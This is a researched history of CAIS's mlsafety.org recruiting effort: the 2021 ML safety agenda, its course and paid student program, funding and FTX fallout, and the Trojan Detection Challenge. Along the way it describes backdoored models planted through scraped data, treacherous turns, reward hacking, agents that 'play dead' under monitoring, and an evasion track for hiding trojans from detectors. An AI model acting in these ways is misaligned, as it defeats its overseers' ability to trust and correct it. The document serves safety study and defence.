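# mlsafety.org: the Center for AI Safety's site for recruiting machine-learning researchers, 2021 to 2026

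## 2021: a safety agenda written for machine-learning researchers

mlsafety.org is a website that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs to bring researchers and students of machine learning into work on AI safety. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote out. The Center for AI Safety, in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, its homepage, describes itself as a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco. Field-building means increasing the number and quality of people in a research field, as distinct from doing the research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, took his doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Schmidt Sciences, in *Community Perspective*, a profile of him as one of its fellows, credits him with influential benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers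 compare models.

In 2021 Hendrycks was still a doctoral student, and he thought AI safety had a recruiting problem. Much of the discussion took place in a small community with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He believed many academics would not listen to talk of human extinction or of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work people can do), though he cited no survey.

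His answer was a paper that academics might read. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which came out that September, laid out four areas of research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks's co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. The four areas later became the outline of the mlsafety.org homepage and the syllabus of *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, a course Hendrycks designed. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), his announcement of the paper on the site AIhub, previewed only robustness, monitoring and alignment.

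### The definition and the four areas

The authors define ML safety as ML research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. They focus on cases where more capable models are likely to be less safe, or where a problem seems likely to get harder during the 2020s.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives three reasons not to wait. First, engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development, according to a report for the US Department of Defense. Second, older software practices do not carry over well, because a trained network consists of numerical weights that nobody can read or patch line by line. Third, competition tempts companies to cut corners. Boeing, for example, hurried the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and two of the planes then crashed within five months, killing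 346 people.

Robustness means building models that withstand attacks and unusual events. Much of the existing work on attacks studied one narrow problem, in which an adversary changes an image slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, where the size of δ, measured by a p-norm, must stay under a small fixed limit. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to study attackers who ignore that limit, or whose methods nobody knows in advance. Someone who writes malware, for example, only needs to get it past the detector and has no reason to make it nearly identical to a harmless program.

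Monitoring covers tools for detecting hazards, misuse and hidden behavior, such as a trojan, or backdoor, that an attacker plants in a model and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition lock that works normally, except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. An attacker can plant a trojan just by posting a few doctored images or snippets of code online, where developers later scrape them as training data. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a contest in which researchers act both as attackers hiding trojans and as auditors looking for them.

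In this scheme, "alignment" has the fairly narrow sense of reducing hazards that come from a model's own goals. Developers cannot write down "human wellbeing" as a formula, so they train on a proxy such as clicks or human approval, and a strong optimizer finds ways to raise the proxy without serving the real goal. In one boat-racing game, a learning agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests treating this as a security problem. If one neural network scores outcomes and a second is rewarded for high scores, training pushes the second to find the first one's errors, much as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier. The paper therefore recommends hardening learned reward functions against attack and testing them regularly for loopholes.

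Systemic safety uses ML to reduce risks in the settings where people use AI, such as insecure software or badly informed institutions. One direction, which the authors call speculative, is a forecasting tool for political leaders and military command centers. To test it, researchers would give the model only data from before a pivotal historical event and see whether it predicts the event. The authors first called this area "External Safety" but had renamed it by the paper's fifth version, dated June 16, 2022.

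### Risk as a product of three factors

An appendix connects the areas through a formula. In its most compact form, which Hendrycks used the following year, it reads:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The first factor stands for how common a hazard, or source of danger, is. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a later companion guide, defines exposure as the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms them when they do. Robustness lowers vulnerability and monitoring lowers exposure. Alignment reduces the hazard itself by making the AI system less dangerous, and systemic safety does so by making the system's surroundings less dangerous.

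The paper illustrates this with a wet floor but gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a lobby floor is wet for 20 hours a month, 50 people cross it each hour, and one crossing in 500 ends in an injury. The result is 20 × 50 × 1/500 = 2 injuries a month. A fan that halves the drying time (systemic safety) reduces that to 1. Adding a warning sign that leaves only 10 people an hour crossing (monitoring) then reduces it to 0.2. If the people crossing are also young adults who are half as likely to get hurt as the average visitor (robustness), it falls to 0.1. The example doesn't include alignment because a floor has no goals.

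Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, and for AI they may not be. A wet floor is just as slippery after someone puts up a sign, but the paper describes digital organisms that evolved to detect when an experimenter was monitoring them and to "play dead" until the monitoring ended. Better monitoring could reduce the risk from a hazard of that kind by less than the multiplication implies.

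The authors also scored each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (flagging inputs or behavior unlike the training data) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A neglectedness score of 1 means that a topic is among the ten most researched at leading conferences, and a tractability score of 3 means that a large effort would produce results quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the scores a rough sketch and warn that if everyone acts on them, the neglected problems will soon be crowded with researchers.

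The paper adds that the scores are not a strategy, and it outlines one with four parts. The field should train people who can build safety measures into advanced systems and operate those systems safely, maintain a research community, establish protocols such as red teaming (in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults), and form partnerships among universities, industry and government. The paper concludes that success depends on "having a large and capable research community", whichever problems turn out to matter most, so a recruiting website was a fairly natural next step.

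### Why the paper kept extinction implicit

Hendrycks explained the paper's tone in a commentary for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest read by people already working on AI safety. He wrote that the problems needed thousands of researchers, and that the goal should be to have over a third of the ML research community working on safety. An agenda about AGI alone, he argued, would never attract that many. He proposed to attract researchers with interesting problems and to make safety research prestigious, rather than argue alignment philosophy with them.

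So the authors deliberately left out the term "AGI". They left existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) implicit, hinted at it, or called it "permanent catastrophe". That phrase appears in the appendix, where a problem gets two or three points for importance only if progress on it would directly reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

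In the commentary, Hendrycks also told the safety community to stop sneering at people who work on near-term problems, and to welcome strong researchers who do not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He wrote about deep learning in general because most ML researchers work on text or images and never use reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), the setting many safety researchers preferred. He argues that safe systems will come from many small improvements, more than a handful of people with the right motives can produce.

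In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author made the existential-risk case explicitly in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for the Effective Altruism Forum. The series returned to many of the same problems and added others, such as training models to avoid gaining more power than a task requires. In the fifth post, they wrote that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then explained how each problem relates to existential risk and what criticisms people make of it. They rated the importance of adversarial robustness at 3, up from 2 in the paper.

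### Do familiar problems bear on extreme risks?

The strategy works only if the research that newcomers find attractive also reduces the risks Hendrycks cares about most. His newsletter commentary connects every problem in the paper to those risks. Several of the connections involve a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until people can no longer correct it and then pursues other plans.

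| Area | Problem | Hendrycks's link to existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Makes it harder for a powerful optimizer to exploit errors in the proxy for its goal |
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events | A powerful system that fails in a novel situation could start optimizing hard for the wrong thing |
| Monitoring | Anomaly and misuse detection | Helps catch engineered pathogens, malicious users and deceptive or rogue systems |
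| Monitoring | Representative outputs | Honest models rule out many treacherous turns |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | Detects latent behavior before it appears |
| Alignment | Value learning | Powerful optimizers must become better than people at learning human values |
| Alignment | Translating values to action | Safe outcomes require models that act on those values |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | "Obvious" (his whole answer) |
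| Alignment | Value clarification | A poor choice of values could become permanent |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Keeps models from working against human values by accident |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | Prevents outsiders from taking control of models or spreading dangerous ones |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | Reduces rash decisions in a crisis |

These arguments are about mechanisms and aren't supported by measurements, and some are much stronger than others. The argument for adversarial robustness is good because, if a neural network encodes the goal, whatever optimizes against that network is an adversary, and the same mathematics applies. The link from trojans to treacherous turns is weaker. Hendrycks and his co-author concede in the 2022 post that trojans at the time mostly made a classifier output the wrong label, and that real hidden behavior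 might be more complex or take a very different form. They also list an objection to anomaly detection, that an alarm is no use once a rogue model is "virtually unstoppable".

Familiar research could also do harm by making models more capable. The post therefore discusses how far progress on each problem would speed up AI in general. Research on adversarial robustness in images posed little risk of this, because training against attacks sharply lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, so nobody would adopt it to build a stronger model. On honesty, the post recommends work on whether models assert what they believe. It avoids the broader aim of truthfulness because a model also becomes more truthful simply by knowing more.

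The weakness of keeping the motive implicit seems to be that it makes researchers harder to steer toward the work that matters most for extreme risks. Both the paper and the 2022 post criticize robustness researchers for concentrating on small changes to images and neglecting unforeseen attacks, which matter more for those risks. A researcher who comes for an interesting problem and for prestige will tend to pick the problem with established benchmarks, and the paper doesn't give the main reason to pick the other one. It does name the neglected directions, which helps. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* went further in 2022 by giving researchers a method for examining their own projects, though a reader has to accept existential risk as a subject before using it.

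Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to tying the field to existential risk at all. They think the framing may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public into believing that safety work deals only with extinction, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. Their examples of the framing include the statement on extinction risk that CAIS published in 2023.

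They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, to see what safety researchers study. The search covered papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". It closed on November 1, 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. After screening titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

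The method somewhat favors that result. "Robust" is common in papers about noisy data, although the screening removed papers that gave no safety motive. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. The review is good evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature on safety makes little reference to extinction, but weaker evidence of how much of all safety work that literature represents.

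It also supports Hendrycks more than its argument suggests. The two works it lists as representative of the largest group, a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs and a benchmark of corrupted images, are both his. He and his critics agree that nobody should have to believe in existential risk before working on safety. But Hendrycks used that risk to decide which problems come first, whereas Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat it as one legitimate concern among many and see safety as a continuation of ordinary engineering practice.

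A related dispute is about what counts as safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the way the field talks about itself conflicts with the simple view that a project belongs to it if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. The 2021 definition also depends on what research is "aimed at". Yet the recruiting plan relied on people whose own aim might be a good problem and a well-cited paper, in the hope that their results would be useful anyway.

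The 2021 paper makes no explicit argument about extinction. But from 2023, anyone who looked up the organization behind mlsafety.org would find the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety says more than 700 researchers and public figures have signed.

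## 2022 and 2023: the course and the paid student program

Hendrycks spent eight months turning the agenda into a course, and this time he discussed existential risk openly. CAIS put Introduction to ML Safety (later shortened to Intro to ML Safety) online for free in August 2022. The first lecture mentions possible existential hazards, and the last part of the course is almost entirely about them.

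In the forum post *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, forum users TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022) explained why they thought the field needed the course. They recommended AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course by the researcher Richard Ngo that had reached hundreds of people, for a conceptual overview. But no course covered empirical safety research, which involves experiments on actual models, and none had the lectures, readings and assignments of a normal university course. Most existing materials also assumed that readers were unusually open to talk of existential risk, which the three did not want to assume of ML researchers.

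### Seven parts and two missing lectures

| Part | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | Written, coding |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans (extreme, unprecedented events) | Written |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | Written, coding |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; detecting emergent behavior | Written, two coding |
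| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (missing); machine ethics | Written, coding |
| Systemic safety | ML for improved decision-making; ML for cyberdefense; cooperative AI | None listed |
| Additional existential risk discussion | Overview; possible existential hazards; balancing safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution (missing); review | Final reflection |

The hazard analysis part comes from safety engineering. Students learn the 2021 paper's three factors of risk and then study several models of how accidents happen. TW123 and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how closely AI safety resembles making cars or planes safe. They thought general lessons from many industries were a good place to start, particularly because some of them, such as information security, also face capable adversaries.

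The course leaves out any line of research that had no experiments on ML systems yet, which would exclude, for example, purely mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason. Two lectures were also missing. The one on power aversion, meaning research to make AI systems less inclined to seek power, was due in the fall because so little empirical work existed. The other was supposed to cover how people and AI systems might shape each other's development, as well as mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that pursues a goal of its own. It depended on unfinished research.

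These are two of the subjects closest to the risks Hendrycks worries about most, so their absence is a bit awkward. CAIS advertised power aversion as a topic for the spring 2023 cohort, but neither lecture was on the schedule for the following summer.

### What a student did in the monitoring part

Students in ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), CAIS's paid summer program for undergraduates, were the first to take the course. Their curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, assigned the five monitoring lectures and the alignment lectures in the seventh week.

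They also read three research papers. For each, they wrote a summary covering every section and described a nontrivial strength or weakness that its authors had not pointed out.

One of the papers presents ViM, a method of anomaly detection for image classifiers. A classifier gives every label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", a photo of a truck has to come out as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. ViM adds an imaginary label, whose score v gets higher the further the network's internal representation of the picture falls outside the patterns typical of its training data. The probability of the imaginary label then serves as the anomaly score:

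Anomaly score = e^v / (e^v + e^dog + e^cat)

Here "dog" and "cat" stand for the scores of those labels. Suppose an ordinary photo of a dog scores 6 for dog, 1 for cat and 1 for the imaginary label. Its anomaly score is about 0.7%. If the truck scores 2, 1 and 3, its anomaly score is about 67%, so an operator who flags everything above 50% would catch it.

One coding assignment was on anomaly detection and the other on detecting trojans. A standard way to find a trojan in an image classifier is to search, for each label, for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier assign that label to every picture. If the patch for one label is far smaller than the rest, it probably resembles the attacker's trigger. The course included trojans mainly because of their possible link to treacherous turns. By summer 2023, participants chose two coding assignments from a list of four that no longer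 included trojan detection.

Finally, students met for an hour's discussion. That week, they had to analyze the claim that monitoring is useless because any serious problem would already be an existential catastrophe. They also had to pick the strongest and weakest criticisms of each research area. The criticisms came from Hendrycks's own 2022 post, so students were judging objections that the course's designer had selected.

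### ML Safety Scholars: ten weeks in summer 2022

CAIS announced MLSS in May 2022, a few weeks after its organizers saw the need for it. Applications closed on May 31 and the program began on June 20. It was fully remote and open to undergraduates, including people about to start university. Applicants needed to know differential calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, but not machine learning.

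The organizers planned a nine-week program of 30 to 40 hours a week. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, with material from MIT, and three on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), mainly with material from the University of Michigan. They then spent three weeks on ML safety, followed by an optional final project that extended the program to ten weeks.

Students read about AI risk from the start. In week one they watched a documentary, and CAIS added $4 to each stipend to pay for it. In week three they had to propose a strategy for getting more ML researchers to do safety-relevant work, roughly the purpose of mlsafety.org itself, and list its pitfalls. In week five they read "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

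Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund was trying out "regranting", in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants. Its staff screened the recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. That speed probably helps explain how MLSS started so quickly. In its first public update, in June 2022, the fund listed up to $490,000 for MLSS, for as many as 100 students. Stipends for the graduates would have cost between $252,000 and $283,500.

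### Who applied, who finished and who left

Most of what is known about the results comes from *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, which Thomas Woodside published in November 2022. Woodside managed the program, so he was reporting on his own work, but he is fairly self-critical.

More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100. Of those, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The graduates lived in 14 countries. About half lived in the United States, and half were in their first or second year of university in fall 2022. Of the graduates, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the program, and 78% reported more than 20.

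Before the course, 90% of MLSS graduates had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. This isn't surprising, because CAIS had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong (another forum where people discuss AI risk) and through effective altruism groups. MLSS taught machine learning to students who were mostly interested in safety already, so it is weak evidence about whether Hendrycks's 2021 plan, to interest machine-learning researchers in safety, would work.

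The dropouts could give more than one reason. Thirteen cited personal, family or health problems, twelve wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight found the material harder or slower than they had expected. The application form had asked whether they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, and many had ticked yes, assuming that CAIS was exaggerating the time required.

Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly a fifth of those admitted, and eight of the 41 dropouts had plagiarized. At least two people seemed to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment and collect the stipend, and CAIS expelled them. Woodside had "naively assumed" that people involved in effective altruism wouldn't cheat, and the few students without that background were no more likely to cheat than the rest. Struggling students cheated more. He partly blames his own rules, because he had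 no detailed plagiarism policy at first and was reluctant to grant extensions.

Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Woodside estimated an odds ratio of 5.5, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. At that ratio, if one man dropped out for every two who finished, 5.5 women dropped out for every two who finished. The more usual 95% interval would be wider, roughly 1.7 to 18, but would still exclude 1, which would mean no difference. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Woodside also had to judge the gender of many students himself, because CAIS only asked for it in the survey at the end.

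Women more often left for personal, family or health reasons, or to spend time on other things, and a higher share of them had plagiarized. Woodside thinks he should have offered extensions more actively and followed up more with students who were falling behind, especially women.

### What the graduates reported

Forty-four of the 63 graduates said MLSS had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said it had made them think it was less important. Most were positive about the program as a whole. Most also said they wouldn't have done it without the stipend, and five said the stipend was their main motive.

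Every graduate answered the survey because CAIS made it a condition of the final payment. The answers were anonymous, so nobody needed to flatter the program to get paid. But CAIS didn't survey the 41 people who left, who had the most reason to be unhappy with the program. If none of them changed their minds about AI safety, the 44 graduates who did are about 42% of everyone who started, compared with 70% of graduates. Woodside acknowledges this bias. He asked dropouts for feedback separately, and it was fairly similar to the rest, though many wanted a lighter workload.

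A change of opinion is also harder to interpret when the curriculum favors one side. Woodside thought he should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and said he would now assign a set by the researcher Katja Grace. Some of the 44 may have been persuaded by good arguments, and others by hearing mostly one side all summer.

His other criticisms concern the teaching. He would cut the machine learning weeks, which were less useful than the rest, and lengthen the deep learning weeks, which went too fast. Students fell behind, so they spent about two weeks on safety instead of the three he had planned. The discussion sections went badly because there weren't enough teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students sat in online breakout rooms with people who had turned their cameras off. Students liked the paper summaries a lot, and several wrote that research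 papers no longer intimidated them.

Woodside wrote that the "real test" would be a later survey of what the students were doing, which he planned for spring 2023. CAIS doesn't appear to have published that survey or any other account of the graduates' careers. It did publish their names and final projects, so an outsider could still look the graduates up.

### The shorter cohorts

CAIS did not run MLSS again. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a July 2023 analysis using CAIS's own models that ranked MLSS low, describes it as discontinued and superseded by Intro to ML Safety. That was an eight-week program built around the safety part alone:

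| Program | Dates | Hours a week | Stipend | Deep learning background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS | Ten weeks from June 20, 2022 | 30 to 40 | $4,500 | Not needed |
| Fall 2022 | September 26 to November 18 | At least 5 | $1,000 | Required |
| Spring 2023 | February 20 to April 21 | At least 5 | $500 | Required |
| Summer 2023 | June 12 to August 14 | 5 to 10 | $500 | Required |

CAIS moved closer to the audience Hendrycks had wanted in 2021 by requiring deep learning. Participants in the first two cohorts also needed multivariable calculus and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. In a typical week they watched about an hour of lectures, spent one to two hours reading and about as long on written work, and joined a one-hour discussion. Most took part online, though a university with its own facilitator could hold sections in person.

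For the fall the Center for AI Safety offered an introductory track for people new to AI safety and an advanced one for people who already knew the arguments about existential risk. It paid facilitators about $30 an hour. Participants who were eligible to work in the United States and put in the minimum 40 hours earned $25 an hour, more than the MLSS students had. Those who weren't eligible to work there could join without pay.

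When the Center for AI Safety advertised the spring cohort of Intro to ML Safety, a reader asked how to choose between it and the alternatives. One of the course's designers replied that it was for people who wanted to know the current research and learn to read papers. The designer said AGI Safety Fundamentals was better for learning about many conceptual research directions, and MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp, was better for engineering skills.

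This version of the program best fits the original plan, but the least is known about it. CAIS does not appear to have published how many people applied to these three cohorts or finished them, and there is no retrospective like Woodside's.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, which had misused its customers' funds (Fortune, 2024), filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, a week before the fall cohort ended. MLSS was already over, but CAIS as a whole had depended heavily on FTX's money.

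In October 2023 the managers of the bankrupt FTX asked the court for a subpoena to find out more about its payments to CAIS. Their motion put the 2022 total at $6.5 million or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). CAIS was founded in April 2022, and its tax filing for that year lists $6.66 million in contributions, according to Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*. If the filing includes all of the FTX money, FTX gave about 98% of those contributions. Some of the money may be missing from the filing, which lists no grants to individuals and doesn't mention MLSS, so another organization may have handled the stipends.

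CAIS had spent about $0.8 million by the end of 2022 and still held $5.9 million in cash. It was in no immediate danger of running out, but it had lost its main donor, and FTX's creditors might want the money back.

That same month, CAIS gained a new donor. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that works with the foundation Good Ventures, awarded it $5.16 million for general support, according to the grant page *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The page doesn't mention FTX, but Open Philanthropy invited applications from other researchers who had lost Future Fund money, so it may have had the collapse in mind here too. It recommended another $4.03 million in April 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax records, lists two Good Ventures grants under 2023 whose total matches these two awards, so the first award seems to have been paid in 2023. In October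 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.87 million, which it labeled an exit grant.

The course continued, with two more cohorts in 2023. The stipend fell from $1,000 to $500 after the bankruptcy, but CAIS gave no reason for the cut. The subpoena request does not seem to have led to a public lawsuit or settlement.

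## 2022 and 2023: conference events, prizes and an estimate of their value

The course was mostly for students. To reach working researchers, CAIS went to the conferences they already attended. Researchers publish most AI work at conferences, which also let independent groups run workshops on narrower subjects. Researchers submit papers to a workshop and present the ones its organizers accept. CAIS held its workshop at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

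A workshop suited Hendrycks's 2021 plan well. Researchers could submit a paper on anomaly detection without caring about extinction or effective altruism, and would get a talk and a line on their CV. But the organizers no longer kept the motive implicit. They wrote in their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), that they knew of no earlier workshop at a leading machine-learning conference that had stressed existential risk and discussed it openly.

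### Prizes for discussing existential risk

The workshop covered the same four areas as the 2021 paper. Monitoring included interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alignment included making systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them.

CAIS offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Authors had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it, and a vague paragraph about the dangers of AI was not supposed to be enough.

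This resembles the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that authors can attach to a paper. One forum commenter compared the sheets to the safety forms he had filled out as a psychology student. He said most people did what they had planned to do anyway and adjusted the form just before the deadline. He thought authors could argue that almost any AI paper helps with existential risk, whether or not it does. His example was a paper on automated forecasting with a sheet at the end. He had spent about two years on AI forecasting and quit because he decided it didn't matter for alignment. If many researchers used the sheets, he expected more "safetywashing", in which people present ordinary research as safety work.

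Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks, replied under the name ThomasW. He agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought blog posts and private conversations were easier to exploit. Without a sheet, he argued, the forecasting researchers would still tell funders that their paper helped with safety, and the critic would have nothing in writing to attack. A sheet also makes researchers say whether their work mainly makes AI more capable. Woodside admitted he would be a bit worried if every conference used the sheets, and preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding.

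His reply is convincing as long as somebody reads the sheets and objects to the bad ones. The workshop mostly met his condition, since its papers were supposed to be about safety and judges decided which explanations were adequate. Still, the prize paid authors for finding a connection, but not for concluding that their work had none.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2021 paper proposed a contest between people who hide trojans and people who look for them. Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and others ran one at NeurIPS from July to November 2022, with $50,000 in prize money from Open Philanthropy. On the contest's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they called trojans the closest modern analogue to a treacherous turn and referred readers to the lectures on mlsafety.org for background.

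*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the tasks and results. For the detection track, the organizers trained 3,000 small image classifiers and put trojans in half of them. To make the trojans hard to find, they started from a clean network and penalized it for becoming unlike other clean networks as it learned the hidden behavior. Entrants received a labeled third of the classifiers to learn from, and had to give each network in a separate test set a suspicion score.

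The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

In two further tracks, entrants knew that a network contained a trojan and had to work out how it behaved. In one they named the label that the trigger produces, and in the other they predicted the trigger's location and shape in the image. The organizers scored the location and shape predictions by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true patches by the total area the two cover.

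Entrants in the evasion track acted as attackers, submitting 200 trojaned networks that each had to respond to its trigger more than 97% of the time. They tried to minimize existing detectors' AUROC. First prize was $10,000 for detection and $5,000 for each of the other three tracks, according to the organizers' page *Prizes* (2022).

| Track | Best result with existing methods | Winning result |
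|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Naming the label (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger (overlap) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasion (AUROC, lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round: detecting an evasion entry (AUROC) | 60.3% | 100% |

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries. For the final round, the organizers used the evasion runner-up's method to train 1,000 new networks, half of them clean. Existing detectors did badly on these, but two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. A trojan that fools every known detector may therefore be easy to catch with a new one. The winning team in the detection track used a surprisingly simple method, fitting a basic statistical model to summary statistics for the weights in each layer.

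Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the evasion scores. Entrants improved their scores by pushing two of the detectors below an AUROC of 50%, but a detector that is reliably wrong becomes useful once someone reverses its answers, which turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%. Even after allowing for this, the winners' trojans were harder to detect than the organizers' own.

I would be more cautious about the detection result.

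Entrants learned from about 500 labeled examples of the same kinds of trojan that appeared in the test. Someone checking a single downloaded model would not have such examples, and no comparable set exists for treacherous turns. The networks were also small, and none of them processed language.

The organizers ran a second edition from July to November 2023 and added a red-teaming track. *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (mmazeika, 2023), the contest listing, shows a $30,000 reward and 179 participants in one part of that track. In *TDC 2023 Update* (2023), Mazeika told entrants that the organizers would name the winners at a NeurIPS workshop that December.

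### The socials

A social is cheaper and simpler than a workshop. People meet in a room at the conference center and talk. Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022), in *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, invited anyone working on or interested in AI safety to a "semi-structured" meetup, encouraged attendees to arrange one-on-one meetings through the conference app, and suggested topics such as interpretability, concrete threat models and AI policy.

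In 2023 CAIS helped organize socials at NeurIPS and at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 300 researchers came to each social, according to *AISN #28*, CAIS's review of the year.

### Other competitions on mlsafety.org

In issue 5 of its ML Safety Newsletter for researchers, CAIS advertised two more competitions with web addresses on mlsafety.org and promised a third.

The largest prize competition offered $625,000 for models that forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before 2023. Entrants competed on Autocast, a benchmark of forecasting questions. A $100,000 warm-up round was due to end on February 10, 2023.

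After FTX collapsed, an entrant asked in *Source of funding* (hrosspet, 2022) whether the prize money came from FTX, because that would affect how risky it was to win any. The organizers didn't answer directly, but replied in January 2023 that they were waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy and that CAIS would pay for a $125,000 round if necessary.

The organizers had also moved the deadline. In *Competition deadline changed* (2022), hrosspet complained that the website now gave June 16, 2023 and that nobody had announced the change on the competition's forum. Another entrant called this "frankly, disrespectful" to people who had already put in work. Autocast's competition page (2022) gives a different end date, April 17. No machine-learning system in the contest came close to human forecasters. It isn't clear whether the organizers ever ran the larger rounds.

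The second competition offered $100,000 for models that can tell when a moral question is ambiguous, so that they can proceed cautiously or call in a person. Its first round was open until May 31, 2023, but there seems to be no public account of the outcome.

In the third, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, CAIS offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total, in prizes of $50,000 to $100,000. Entrants only had to write a short description of a benchmark. The judges were Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns, and the Future Fund's regranting program provided the money.

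Readers soon asked what the FTX bankruptcy meant for the prize. One commenter replied to the announcement that CAIS hadn't canceled the prize, but another later wrote that it had. Oliver Zhang of CAIS, posting as Oliver Z, confirmed that a competition had lost its funding in the collapse, almost certainly this one. CAIS revived the idea in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences (*$250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*, 2024).

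### Quality-adjusted research years

In July 2023 CAIS published models that estimate the value of MLSS and several of these programs in the same unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the ML research community. The definition assumes that the scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

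For each participant, the modelers add up the expected QARYs over the next 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. CAIS set it at 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Relevance is 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for trojans and 100 for power aversion. A program's benefit is the QARYs expected with it minus those expected without it.

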